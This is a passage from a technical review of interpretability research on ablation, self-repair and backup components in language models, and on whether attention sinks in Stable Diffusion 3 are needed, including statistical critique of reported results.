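Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of removing each group. The margin of the intact model was 2.57.

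| Heads ablated | Losses from ablating each head alone, added up | Loss from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduces the margin by little more than a tenth, while removing both reduces it by half. A researcher who tested the groups only separately would have concluded that GPT-2 makes little use of either.

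Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads directly adds to the right name's margin. The three name movers add 2.52 in the intact model. After their removal, the contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39. The eight backups therefore supply only about half of the extra contribution from attention heads, so a joint ablation limited to known backups can still underestimate what the original heads did.

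### Direct effect, total effect and the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a much larger language model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on a different task, factual recall. They used 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn and recorded the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

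They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the logit when the researcher replaces the layer's output but holds all other layers at their values from the intact run. The total effect is the change when the later layers recompute, as in an ordinary ablation.

The residual stream makes the two easy to compare. It is a sum of the layers' outputs, so if the final normalisation stays fixed, the logit is also a sum, with an amount $d_j$ from each layer $j$. Suppose the researcher ablates layer $a$ with a substitute that adds nothing to this logit. The logit then changes by

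$$\Delta y = -d_a + \sum_{j>a} \Delta d_j$$

The left side is the total effect, $-d_a$ is the direct effect, and the sum is the compensation. If a layer adds 1.0 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, the later layers must add 0.7 more than before.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation also changes the input to later layers.

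McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation and took values from 15 other prompts each time, because the result varied a lot between replacements. On average, the replacements reduced the layer's own contribution to the chosen token to about zero, as the formula assumes.

The later layers responded in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

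The two responses have different implications for whether the ablated part was idle. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the layer lowers the logit by 0.3 because that was the layer's net contribution, and no other layer has replaced it. In the Hydra case, the full 1.0 reaches the output before the ablation, and another layer supplies 0.7 only once the first layer is gone. The logit falls by 0.3 in both cases, so telling them apart requires recording what the later layers contribute before and after the ablation.

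At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because they supply input that the rest of the network needs. The last layers have too few layers after them for much compensation.

A 70% repair leaves only 30% of a layer's contribution for an ablation to detect. If a study treats changes below some threshold as negligible, a layer could contribute more than three times that threshold and still be judged idle. But the repair was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth, so a sensitive enough measure would usually still have detected a loss.

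Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this kind of compensation. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can compensate for the loss.

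### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time, on text of the kind the models were trained on. In their main test, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, and they repeated the measurements on other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. Like McGrath and colleagues, they used resample ablation, here replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text.

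They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. A typical head matters for only a small share of tokens, so several of their measurements use only the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest.

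Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was usually partial. For the same head, the amount varied widely from token to token. It ranged from close to zero to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of ablating it. A researcher therefore cannot recover a head's true contribution by multiplying an ablation result by a fixed factor.

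#### The final normalisation layer

Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length before the model computes the logits. In Pythia-1B, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Ablating last-layer heads still produced self-repair, which only the normalisation could have caused.

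A head that strongly supports the correct token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter, so the division is by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains gets larger. If $y$ is the original logit and $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

$$\Delta y = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,y + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

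Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

How often the normalisation scale shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, Rushing and Nanda found that the scale shrank in 91% of cases when they used values from other text, in 99% when they used mean values and in every case when they used zeros. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend either holding the normalisation scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

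One paper estimates that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but elsewhere it gives the figure as up to around 30% of the self-repair, which is a smaller amount. It presents the number as a sign of a tendency, not a precise measurement.

Nothing about this mechanism suggests that training produced it to protect the model. Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that many cases of self-repair are side effects of pushing a network into states it never normally reaches. This possibility matters more for explaining why self-repair exists than for interpreting a null result, because the ablation understates the head's contribution either way.

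#### Neurons, and heads that share a task

Much of the remaining repair came from MLP neurons that normally counteract the ablated head and did so less after its removal. A few neurons often accounted for a large share of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most active repairing neuron compensated for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. A joint ablation that removes the head and the neurons that compensate for it on one prompt may therefore miss the neurons that compensate on another.

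Rushing and Nanda also offer a broader explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the task is finished. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the task.

The backup name movers fit this account. They also move names on more general text, so they are not active only when the main name movers are removed. When Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backup heads began moving names on the original task as well. But other components did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal,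 but it is a reason not to assume that every component has a substitute.

### Finding the component that took over

Gong and colleagues begin by proving that the usual measurements on an intact network may not be enough to find a backup. They consider each unit's activation, the effect of ablating the unit, and the effect of changing it very slightly (its derivative).

Let $q$ be 1 while a primary component is present and 0 once a researcher has removed it. Let the output be

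$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w$$

where $b$ is a backup unit with the value 1 and $w$ is the contribution that the network needs. A second unit, $n$, also has the value 1 but no connection to the output.

When the primary component is present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 for any value of $b$. Ablating either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$, the same as for $n$. All three measurements are therefore the same for both units, so we cannot identify the backup from any score computed from them.

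Removing the primary component sets $q = 0$. The bracket then becomes $b$, which is 1, so the output is still intact. Ablating $b$ as well removes $w$, whereas ablating $n$ still has no effect. In the toy backup network described earlier, the backup's activation rose when the other unit was gone. Here $b$ is 1 throughout, so only the second ablation reveals the role of $b$.

The proof shows only that such a case is possible, and the real backups in GPT-2 are not this well hidden. Gong and colleagues found most of the documented ones without any ablation, by measuring how closely each head's activity rose and fell with that of the name movers. Their method uses information about pairs of components, which the proof leaves out.

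#### How conditional co-ablation works

Their own method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, turns the second half of the proof into a search. The researcher first chooses the primary components, then carries out these steps:

1. Ablate each other component alone in the intact network and measure how far the output moves.
2. Ablate all the primary components together and take the resulting output as a new baseline.
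3. With the primary components still missing, ablate each other component again and measure how far the output moves from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the components by the difference.

A component whose effect stays the same scores near zero, whether it is important in both states or in neither. A backup scores high because its effect grows.

The measure of movement is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves this measure unchanged, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same.

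The subtraction also has an exact meaning in terms of joint ablations. With a single primary component $s$, let $\delta_u$, $\delta_s$ and $\delta_{us}$ be the changes in the logits from ablating a candidate $u$, ablating $s$, and ablating both. The candidate's effect after the removal of $s$ is $\delta_{us}-\delta_s$, so its effect has changed by

$$(\delta_{us} - \delta_s) - \delta_u$$

This is the part of the joint damage that the two separate ablations don't predict. With several primary components, the same subtraction gives the sum of all such interactions between $u$ and any group of them, so the researcher does not have to test every group. However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2, the method needs 283 ablation experiments, while testing each candidate with each of the three name movers separately would need 567.

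#### What the method found

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablation gave 0.60, and the best gradient method applied to the intact network gave 0.67. Measuring only after removing the name movers gave 0.76. CoAx, which compares the network before and after that removal, gave 0.94, and it stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement value was zero, a mean, a value from another prompt or random noise.

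Two checks support the result. Among 5,000 random sets of three heads, those that did about as much damage as the name movers gave a score of only 0.40 when removed, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed. Holding the normalisation scales fixed raised the score to 0.98, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling does not account for most of that growth.

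The original list of backups also came from an experiment that ablated the name movers, so the method might just have repeated that experiment. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to draw up a second list of five heads that attended to and copied names but contributed little to the answer. CoAx scored 0.98 on this list, while single ablation scored 0.44.

To test whether the selected heads produce the repair, they ablated the name movers while holding the selected heads at their values from the intact run, so that those heads could not respond. Holding the eight documented backups reduced the margin by 0.57, and holding CoAx's top eight reduced it by 0.90. However, holding the top eight from a gradient method, which included none of the documented backups, reduced it by 1.36. A large reduction in this test is therefore not enough to identify a backup.

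CoAx is better at narrowing the search for backup heads than at identifying them exactly. Its top eight included only four of the eight documented backups. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. CoAx scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

In eight other language models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by CoAx caused more damage than random ones in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. Heads chosen by a gradient method that uses only the intact network caused 6.9 times as much damage as random ones on average, and those chosen by single ablation caused more damage than CoAx's in three of the eight models. It remains unclear whether the two-state comparison is generally the best way to find such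 heads.

### Random and adversarial partial ablations

A researcher using CoAx has to name the primary components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a test that ablates many components at once, in many combinations. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. For each token in a text, a second neural network estimates which pieces the model needs, selecting 205 on average.

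Every piece gets an importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the piece by a mask $m$ that can take any value from $g$ to 1. The test can therefore keep, shrink or remove a piece with importance 0, but it must leave a piece with importance 1 whole. The output should stay nearly the same for every allowed combination of masks.

Bushnaq and colleagues sample these combinations in two ways. Stochastic masks are random numbers from the allowed range. Adversarial masks come from a search that adjusts all the masks step by step in whatever direction damages the output most. Training counts damage under either kind of mask as an error, so the system learns not to label a piece unimportant if the output depends on it under some combination.

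An adversarial search over subsets of the supposedly unimportant pieces is much stricter than removing them all once. Removing both members of a cancelling pair, like the one among the toy networks, leaves the output unchanged, so a single joint ablation would label both unimportant. The search would remove only one, which changes the output. It would also reveal the mistake if two duplicates were both labelled unimportant, because it would remove them together.

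But the test misses some hidden roles, because pieces with importance 1 always stay in place. If one of two duplicates counts as important, the other can vary freely without changing the output, so it passes as unimportant. The same applies to the backup unit in the proof by Gong and colleagues, as long as the primary component counts as important. A piece that passes is therefore dispensable while the important pieces are intact. Functional idleness is a stronger claim, because it also covers cases where those pieces are missing.

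The adversarial test is much harder to pass than the random one. Random masks raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, the level it had reached after only about 27% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage from adversarial masks as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Masking some combinations of pieces labelled unimportant can therefore wreck the output.

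Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they doubt complete robustness is the right goal. A long enough search can combine tiny stray effects from thousands of unused pieces into a large disturbance that would never arise otherwise. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations someone might realistically perform. For a claim that part of an image generator is idle, those would include removing that part along with others a developer might want to delete.

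### Testing a diffusion backbone for self-repair

All of these measurements come from language models. McGrath and colleagues note that their causal framework can include diffusion models if the random noise counts as an extra input, but they did not measure self-repair in one. A diffusion transformer has some of the same ingredients for self-repair, since its blocks add their outputs to a residual stream and it contains normalisation layers. But its backbone predicts noise or velocity at every position of an array, so there is no single correct logit to track, and enlarging the remaining contributions need not bring the prediction closer to the original.

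The comparison of direct and total effects still carries over. A researcher can give the backbone one noisy image $x_t$ and ablate a component while holding all later blocks and the normalisation scales at their original values. Call the resulting change in the prediction $\delta_{\text{dir}}$. The researcher then repeats the ablation on the same $x_t$ but lets the later blocks recompute, which gives $\delta_{\text{tot}}$. The share of the direct change that the rest of the network has undone is

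$$r = 1 - \frac{\langle \delta_{\text{tot}},\, \delta_{\text{dir}}\rangle}{\lVert \delta_{\text{dir}}\rVert^2}$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the total change is 30% of the direct change and points the same way, $r$ is 0.7. A component that acts only by supplying input to later blocks has a direct change near zero, and for such a component this measure is useless.

The test has to use a single call of the backbone, so that corrections by later denoising steps don't count as self-repair. The value of $r$ may also differ between steps.

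If $r$ is large, the next step is to look for the components responsible, either with a search like CoAx or by removing likely substitutes together. For example, removing attention sinks from several layers at once prevents a sink in one layer from compensating for the loss of a sink in another, but leaves every other kind of substitute in place.

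## Attention sinks in Stable Diffusion 3: unchanged scores, changed pictures

Wu and Summa ran this experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), masking the strongest sinks in a single layer and in three layers at once. Earlier work had suggested that language models depend on their sinks, because disrupting them can make the output worse, and Wu and Summa tested whether the same is true of an image generator. This matters in practice because some methods for speeding up generation keep the most attended tokens and others may drop them. Masking the sinks hardly changed the standard scores for prompt match and human preference, but it visibly changed the pictures.

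### Finding and masking the sinks

In a language model, the sink is usually the first token. SD3 has no such fixed sink, so Wu and Summa looked for sinks separately in every attention head at every denoising step. They ranked the tokens in the joint sequence of text and image by the average attention each one received:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The $k$ tokens with the largest $m_j$ are the head's sinks at that step.

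Layers 6, 12 and 18 served as samples of the early, middle and late backbone. A head's strongest sink received on average 1.9% of the attention in layer 6, 9.5% in layer 12 and 5.1% in layer 18. The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so an equal split would give each about 0.02%. The sinks were strongest in the early, noisy steps. All but one of the 48,000 recorded sinks were text tokens, though the definition favours text. Most of the attending tokens are image tokens, so the average attention a token receives mainly reflects what image tokens attend to.

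To mask a sink, Wu and Summa subtracted 10,000 from its attention score before the softmax. In layer 12, this cut the top sink's share of attention from 9.5% to less than 0.001%, and the softmax redistributed that attention to the other tokens. In a second kind of test, they left the attention weights unchanged and replaced a token's value vector with zeros, the average value vector, or a blend of the average and the original.

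The main experiment used masking on 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. For each prompt, Wu and Summa used 20 denoising steps to generate two pictures from the same seed, one with masking and one without. They masked each head's top sink in layer 12, then the top sink in layers 6, 12 and 18 together, and finally the top five sinks in layer 12. Their check with the ablation code switched off produced pixel-identical pictures, so any difference within a pair comes from the masking.

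Masking a sink in layer 12 leaves the token available to other layers, and other components may compensate for the loss, as they do in language models. Wu and Summa therefore limit their claim to "inference-time aggregation necessity", meaning whether the trained network needs the sink's value vector in that layer to maintain its scores.

### The scores hold for the average prompt

| Sinks masked | Change in CLIP-T (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS | FID against untouched pictures |
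|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 | 432 |
| Top 1, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 | 992 |
| Top 5, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 | 996 |

A claim of no harm requires the lower end of each CLIP-T interval to stay above −0.002, the margin Wu and Summa use for a negligible change, and it does in all three conditions. Another table in the paper gives the first and third changes the opposite sign, but both versions lie inside the margin. This is good evidence that SD3 keeps its CLIP-T score without these sinks for the average GenEval prompt.

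Masking one sink per head did not detectably change the HPS-v2 score. Masking five lowered it by 0.0020, which is less than 1% of the score but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001).

Wu and Summa also report no loss in ImageReward, but on weaker evidence. Their ImageReward intervals come from a sweep over 32 prompts in which they suppressed attention by different amounts. Full suppression changed the score by −0.030, with an interval from −0.120 to +0.029. They had decided to call a curve flat if no average change exceeded 0.05 and every interval included zero. This result meets both conditions, but its interval includes losses of up to 0.120, more than twice the 0.05 limit.

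Masking sinks also left CLIP-T nearly unchanged in other tests. On 5,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, masking the top sink in layer 12 changed the average CLIP-T by less than 0.0005. Wu and Summa also masked sinks in the middle block of SDXL, which has a U-Net, on 100 prompts. CLIP-T changed by +0.0004 with masking in self-attention, where image tokens attend to one another, and by −0.0003 with masking in cross-attention to the text. Both intervals lie inside the margin. The early and late blocks of SDXL remain untested.

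To avoid relying only on CLIP, they also scored the 553 SD3 picture pairs with BLIP2-VQA, a network that answers questions about images, and again found no detectable effect.

### The pictures change, and more sinks cost preference

LPIPS between the paired pictures ranged from 0.19 to 0.31 in SD3. In the examples that Wu and Summa show, the requested object is usually still there, but the layout, viewpoint or style is different. LPIPS was lower in SDXL, at 0.045 for self-attention and 0.077 for cross-attention.

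To find out whether masking any token would do the same, they compared sinks with randomly chosen tokens on 64 prompts. For this test they ranked tokens by their attention averaged over all heads in layer 12 and masked the same ones in every head. Masking one sink changed the picture about six times as much as masking one random token (LPIPS of 0.347 against 0.053), and masking five sinks changed it about four times as much as masking five random tokens (0.436 against 0.104).

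The 0.347 is also far above the 0.189 they got when each head lost its own top sink, probably because a token hidden from one head could still reach the layer's output through another head. Hiding it from all heads blocks every such route in that layer.

The drift also grew with the guidance scale, nearly in proportion. LPIPS was 0.07 at a scale of 3, 0.19 at 7.5 and 0.31 at 12. The formula for classifier-free guidance implies roughly this pattern if masking mostly alters the prediction made with the prompt, because guidance multiplies such a change by the scale. That would fit with the sinks being text tokens. But LPIPS is not a linear measure, and strong guidance may magnify other disturbances too.

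With more tokens masked, the preference score began to fall specifically for sinks. Wu and Summa subtracted the effect of random masking from the effect of sink masking, again on 64 prompts:

| Tokens masked in layer 12 | HPS-v2, sinks minus random tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 | −0.005 to +0.002 |
| 10 | −0.005 | −0.008 to −0.001 |
| 50 | −0.020 | −0.026 to −0.013 |

Masking 10 or 50 sinks lowers HPS-v2 more than masking the same number of random tokens. The test detected no difference when only one token was masked, but the interval includes a loss of 0.005, the same size as the effect detected at 10. The experiment is therefore too small to show that the effect begins only at 10.

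CLIP-T has the same problem in this smaller experiment. Wu and Summa write that CLIP-T stays robust at every budget up to 50 tokens, and every interval includes zero. But the interval extends to −0.005 when they mask 10 sinks and to −0.008, four times the margin, when they mask 50. They chose the margin for 553 prompts, and sampling error is about three times larger with 64. These results did not show a loss of prompt match, which is weaker than the equivalence they established with 553 prompts.

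### What masking and zeroing do to a head

Masking a token leaves a head with $\bar o$, the weighted average of the other value vectors, while zeroing only removes the token's own contribution. Let $a$ be the share of attention that goes to the sink, $v$ the sink's value vector and $o$ the head's normal output. Since $o = a v + (1-a)\,\bar o$, the two changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = \bar o - o = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1-a}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} = -a v$$

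In layer 12 of SD3 the average share was $a = 0.095$, so $a/(1-a)$ is about 0.105. How much each ablation does then depends on the sink's value vector:

| Value vector of the sink | Change from masking | Change from zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| $v = 0$ | $+0.105\,o$ | $0$ |
| $v = o$ | $0$ | $-0.095\,o$ |
| $v = -o$ | $+0.210\,o$ | $+0.095\,o$ |
| $v = 5o$ | $-0.420\,o$ | $-0.475\,o$ |

Masking has no effect on the head's output if the sink's value vector equals that output, because the other tokens' value vectors then average to the same output. Zeroing has no effect if the sink's value vector is zero. Both ablations can leave the head's output unchanged only if that output is already zero or the token gives the sink no attention.

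The 9.5% is an average over heads and attending tokens, and the effect of masking rises steeply with $a$. If one token in ten gave the sink 95% of its attention and the rest gave it none, the average would still be 9.5%. With $v = 0$, masking would then multiply the head's output by 20 for that one token and leave the other nine unchanged. The average share is therefore a poor guide to how much masking affects any particular token.

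### Why zeroing a sink may find nothing

A head must distribute its attention even when it can add nothing useful to a token. If most of that attention goes to a sink with a value vector near zero, the head's output is close to zero and the token passes on almost unchanged. The sink absorbs attention that would otherwise bring in unwanted content.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink can only silence a head in this way if its value vector is short. Suppose the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no token's value vector is longer than $V$. Then

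$$\lVert v\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink takes 95% of the attention and the head's output is exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about $0.05V$ long. If the sink takes 9.5%, the average in SD3, the bound is $9.5V$, which is too loose to rule anything out. A sink with that share could not bring a head's output to zero on its own, although some heads may have much stronger sinks.

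Zeroing the value of a sink that absorbs attention leaves the output unchanged, because that value was already contributing nothing. Zeroing an idle token also changes nothing, so a null result isn't evidence that the sink is idle rather than absorbing attention. Masking the sink does distinguish the two cases, because it forces any attention weight the sink absorbed onto the other tokens.

Fesser and colleagues tested this in pretrained vision transformers, which turn images into features for tasks such as classification. For sinks with very short value vectors, zeroing the value hardly changed the final layer's features, while masking attention to the sink changed them much more. They also found sinks that look similar in a map of attention weights but have value vectors of ordinary length and add a similar contribution to many tokens at once. For these sinks, zeroing and masking each had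 a large effect.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that zeroing the first token's value vector had little effect in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention. But *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes sink value vectors that are short but point away from those of content tokens. Zeroing them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted the output of some otherwise quiet heads towards the content tokens.

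A short vector can have this effect if its weight is large. Suppose a sink has 90% of the attention and $v = -0.1\,\bar o$. The sink contributes $-0.09\,\bar o$ and the other tokens contribute $0.1\,\bar o$, so the head outputs $0.01\,\bar o$. Zeroing the sink's value raises that to $0.1\,\bar o$, ten times as much.

A researcher therefore needs to measure the value vectors before deciding what a sink does. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, using a network that controls a robot arm and, like SD3, generates its output by gradual denoising. Earlier researchers had called the first and last action tokens sinks because they attract extra attention, but Zheng and colleagues found that these tokens had value vectors of normal length. The token that combined high attention with a short value vector was a marker at the start of the input, and the robot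 succeeded more often when they zeroed its value.

For SD3, Wu and Summa recorded attention shares, the spread of attention and the size of the attention layer's output, but not the length of the sinks' value vectors. Their value-replacement test found no effect on 32 prompts, but it may have targeted the wrong token. The check they report for these sweeps, a 44,000-fold reduction in attention, concerns the first token in the sequence. They had used that token as a stand-in for the sink before discovering that it is almost never the most attended one. If the replacement test used it too, its result doesn't apply to SD3's real sinks.

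### What the averages can hide

The large experiment masked the real sinks, and its CLIP-T result is the strongest evidence that they are unnecessary. But it concerns the mean score, which can hide rare failures, as in the earlier example of prompts for lettering. If five or six of the 553 pictures (1%) each lost 0.1 in CLIP-T, the mean would fall by only 0.001, half the margin. A loss of 0.1 is nearly a third of the average score for untouched SD3 pictures in the 32-prompt tests (0.329).

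The published interval gives some idea of whether this could have happened. For the top sink in layer 12, it extends 0.0012 to either side of its centre. With 553 prompts, this implies that the change on a single prompt had a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{0.0012}{1.96}\times\sqrt{553} \approx 0.014$$

This is seven times the margin. CLIP-T changed by much more than 0.002 on at least some prompts, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

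The standard deviation of 0.014 also limits how many pictures can have had a large drop in score. It means that the squared changes average about 0.0002. A loss of 0.1 contributes a square of 0.01, so at most about 2% of the prompts, or 11 pictures, can have lost that much. A list of the largest individual losses would show how many did, and Wu and Summa's paired design already produces the data for it.

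Wu and Summa also grouped the prompts by type of task, which can reveal changes that the average hides. Only the counting group fell outside the margin, with CLIP-T rising by 0.0022. This is weak evidence of better counting, because CLIP-T often fails to detect wrong numbers of objects.

Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not its test, in which an object detector checks whether the requested things are in the picture. They say that finding subtle compositional errors may require a detector or human judges. In a later study, *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed sink tokens from another generator, FLUX.1. Its official GenEval score fell from 67.1 to 64.8 while ImageReward rose slightly, which suggests that the choice of test matters.

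### What the random tokens control for

The comparison with random tokens shows that the drift depends on which tokens one masks. It doesn't show what makes sinks different, because Wu and Summa matched the number of tokens but not the attention they receive. In layer 12, the average top sink receives 9.5% of the attention, while the more than 4,200 other tokens average about 0.02% each. By the masking formula, masking a token with so little attention should barely change a head's output, whatever the token's value vector contains.

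The sixfold difference in LPIPS accompanies a difference in attention share of up to several hundredfold. The LPIPS difference could mean that sinks carry "structured trajectory-level information", as Wu and Summa suggest, or that moving a tenth of a layer's attention changes the picture more than moving almost none.

A control matched for attention would mask enough ordinary tokens to equal the sink's share of attention, roughly 440 in layer 12. If this changed the pictures as much as removing the sink does, the sink's attention share would explain the change. If the pictures changed less, the sink's content or position would matter too. The drop in HPS-v2 at 10 and 50 tokens also lacks this control.

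The sinks and the random tokens may also differ in kind, since nearly all sinks are text tokens, while a token drawn at random from the whole sequence is almost certainly an image token. In a separate test, masking only the text sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.160, and masking only the most attended image tokens gave 0.037. Random text tokens would therefore be a fairer comparison than random tokens of any kind.

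Hiding one random token in a single layer still produced an LPIPS of 0.053. The denoising loop feeds every small change into the next step, so almost any disturbance alters the final picture a little. A changed picture is therefore weak evidence that a component has a particular job. The size of the change has to be compared with the effect of an equally strong but arbitrary disturbance.

### Different pictures, or worse ones?

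Wu and Summa reply that a different picture isn't necessarily worse. Changing the seed also changes the picture, and nobody counts that as damage. They argue that masking sinks replaces each picture with another that the model could have produced. In their summary for general readers, they write that heavily attended tokens can "shape the visual path of generation" without being required for the prompt's meaning.

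The FID values fit this account less well than the LPIPS values do. Masking sinks gave FIDs of 432 to 996. Wu and Summa got 115 from changing only the seed and 331 from changing the sampler, the most disruptive of the ordinary settings they tried.

The seed comparison used 100 pictures per set and the masking comparison used 553, which probably makes the gap between their FIDs look smaller than it is. Two sets from the same distribution have a true FID of zero, so the seed comparison's 115 is entirely sampling error and would shrink with more pictures. Masking the top sink on the 5,000 COCO captions gave an FID of 727, and sampling error should be much smaller there.

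These numbers suggest that masking moves the whole distribution of pictures, which a new seed doesn't do. They don't show whether the pictures become different but equally good compositions, less varied, or slightly worse in a way that the scores don't detect. Wu and Summa's FID can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares masked pictures with unmasked ones. Comparing both sets with real photographs would help, and so would human judges. Wu and Summa acknowledge that their study "does not evaluate perceptual fidelity via human studies".

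How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants any good picture of a dog can accept a different dog. But Wu and Summa advise caution about removing sinks in video or image editing, where a picture has to stay consistent with an earlier one.

SD3 can maintain its average CLIP-T on GenEval prompts without the sinks that Wu and Summa masked, as long as the rest of the network is intact. But those sinks are not idle, because they affect the picture that a given prompt and seed produce. Wu and Summa mostly limit their claim to the average score, but in one passage they call the most attended tokens "non-functional even in heads that remain active", which their own LPIPS results contradict.

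### A proof that some tasks need a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, seems at first to contradict even the narrower claim. The paper studies a small artificial task in which the input is a sequence of random vectors that begins with a fixed start token and contains one marked trigger token. The network must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Some heads in real language models behave similarly, gathering information when a certain kind of token appears and otherwise doing nothing.

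Ran-Milo proves that any single softmax attention layer that performs this task with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. Attention weights must sum to one, so a position that should output zero still has to put its weight somewhere. If it gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens, its output could stay at zero only if the layer's value vectors contained none of the information in those tokens. But then the trigger position would have nothing to average, and the layer would fail there.

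In a network of several attention layers, the proof guarantees a sink at one or more positions in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that performs the task perfectly without any sink, by replacing the softmax with ReLU so that the attention weights don't have to sum to one. So for this task, the sink is a consequence of the softmax.

This sink is provably necessary for the task, but of the two ablations, only masking makes the model fail. The first position can attend only to itself, so its output is the start token's own contribution, which the task requires to be zero. That contribution is therefore close to zero everywhere, and zeroing the token's value vector changes almost nothing. Masking the token moves all the attention onto ordinary tokens, so positions that should output zero instead output a mixture of those tokens' contents.

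Wu and Summa answer that Ran-Milo's analysis does not directly apply to their result, which concerns how well generated images match their prompts. His proof relies on each position attending only to itself and earlier ones, while SD3's tokens attend in both directions. He also requires the right output at every position, whereas CLIP-T gives a single number for a whole picture. A head in SD3 could use a sink to contribute almost nothing, and masking the sink could add unwanted content to many tokens without noticeably changing the average score.

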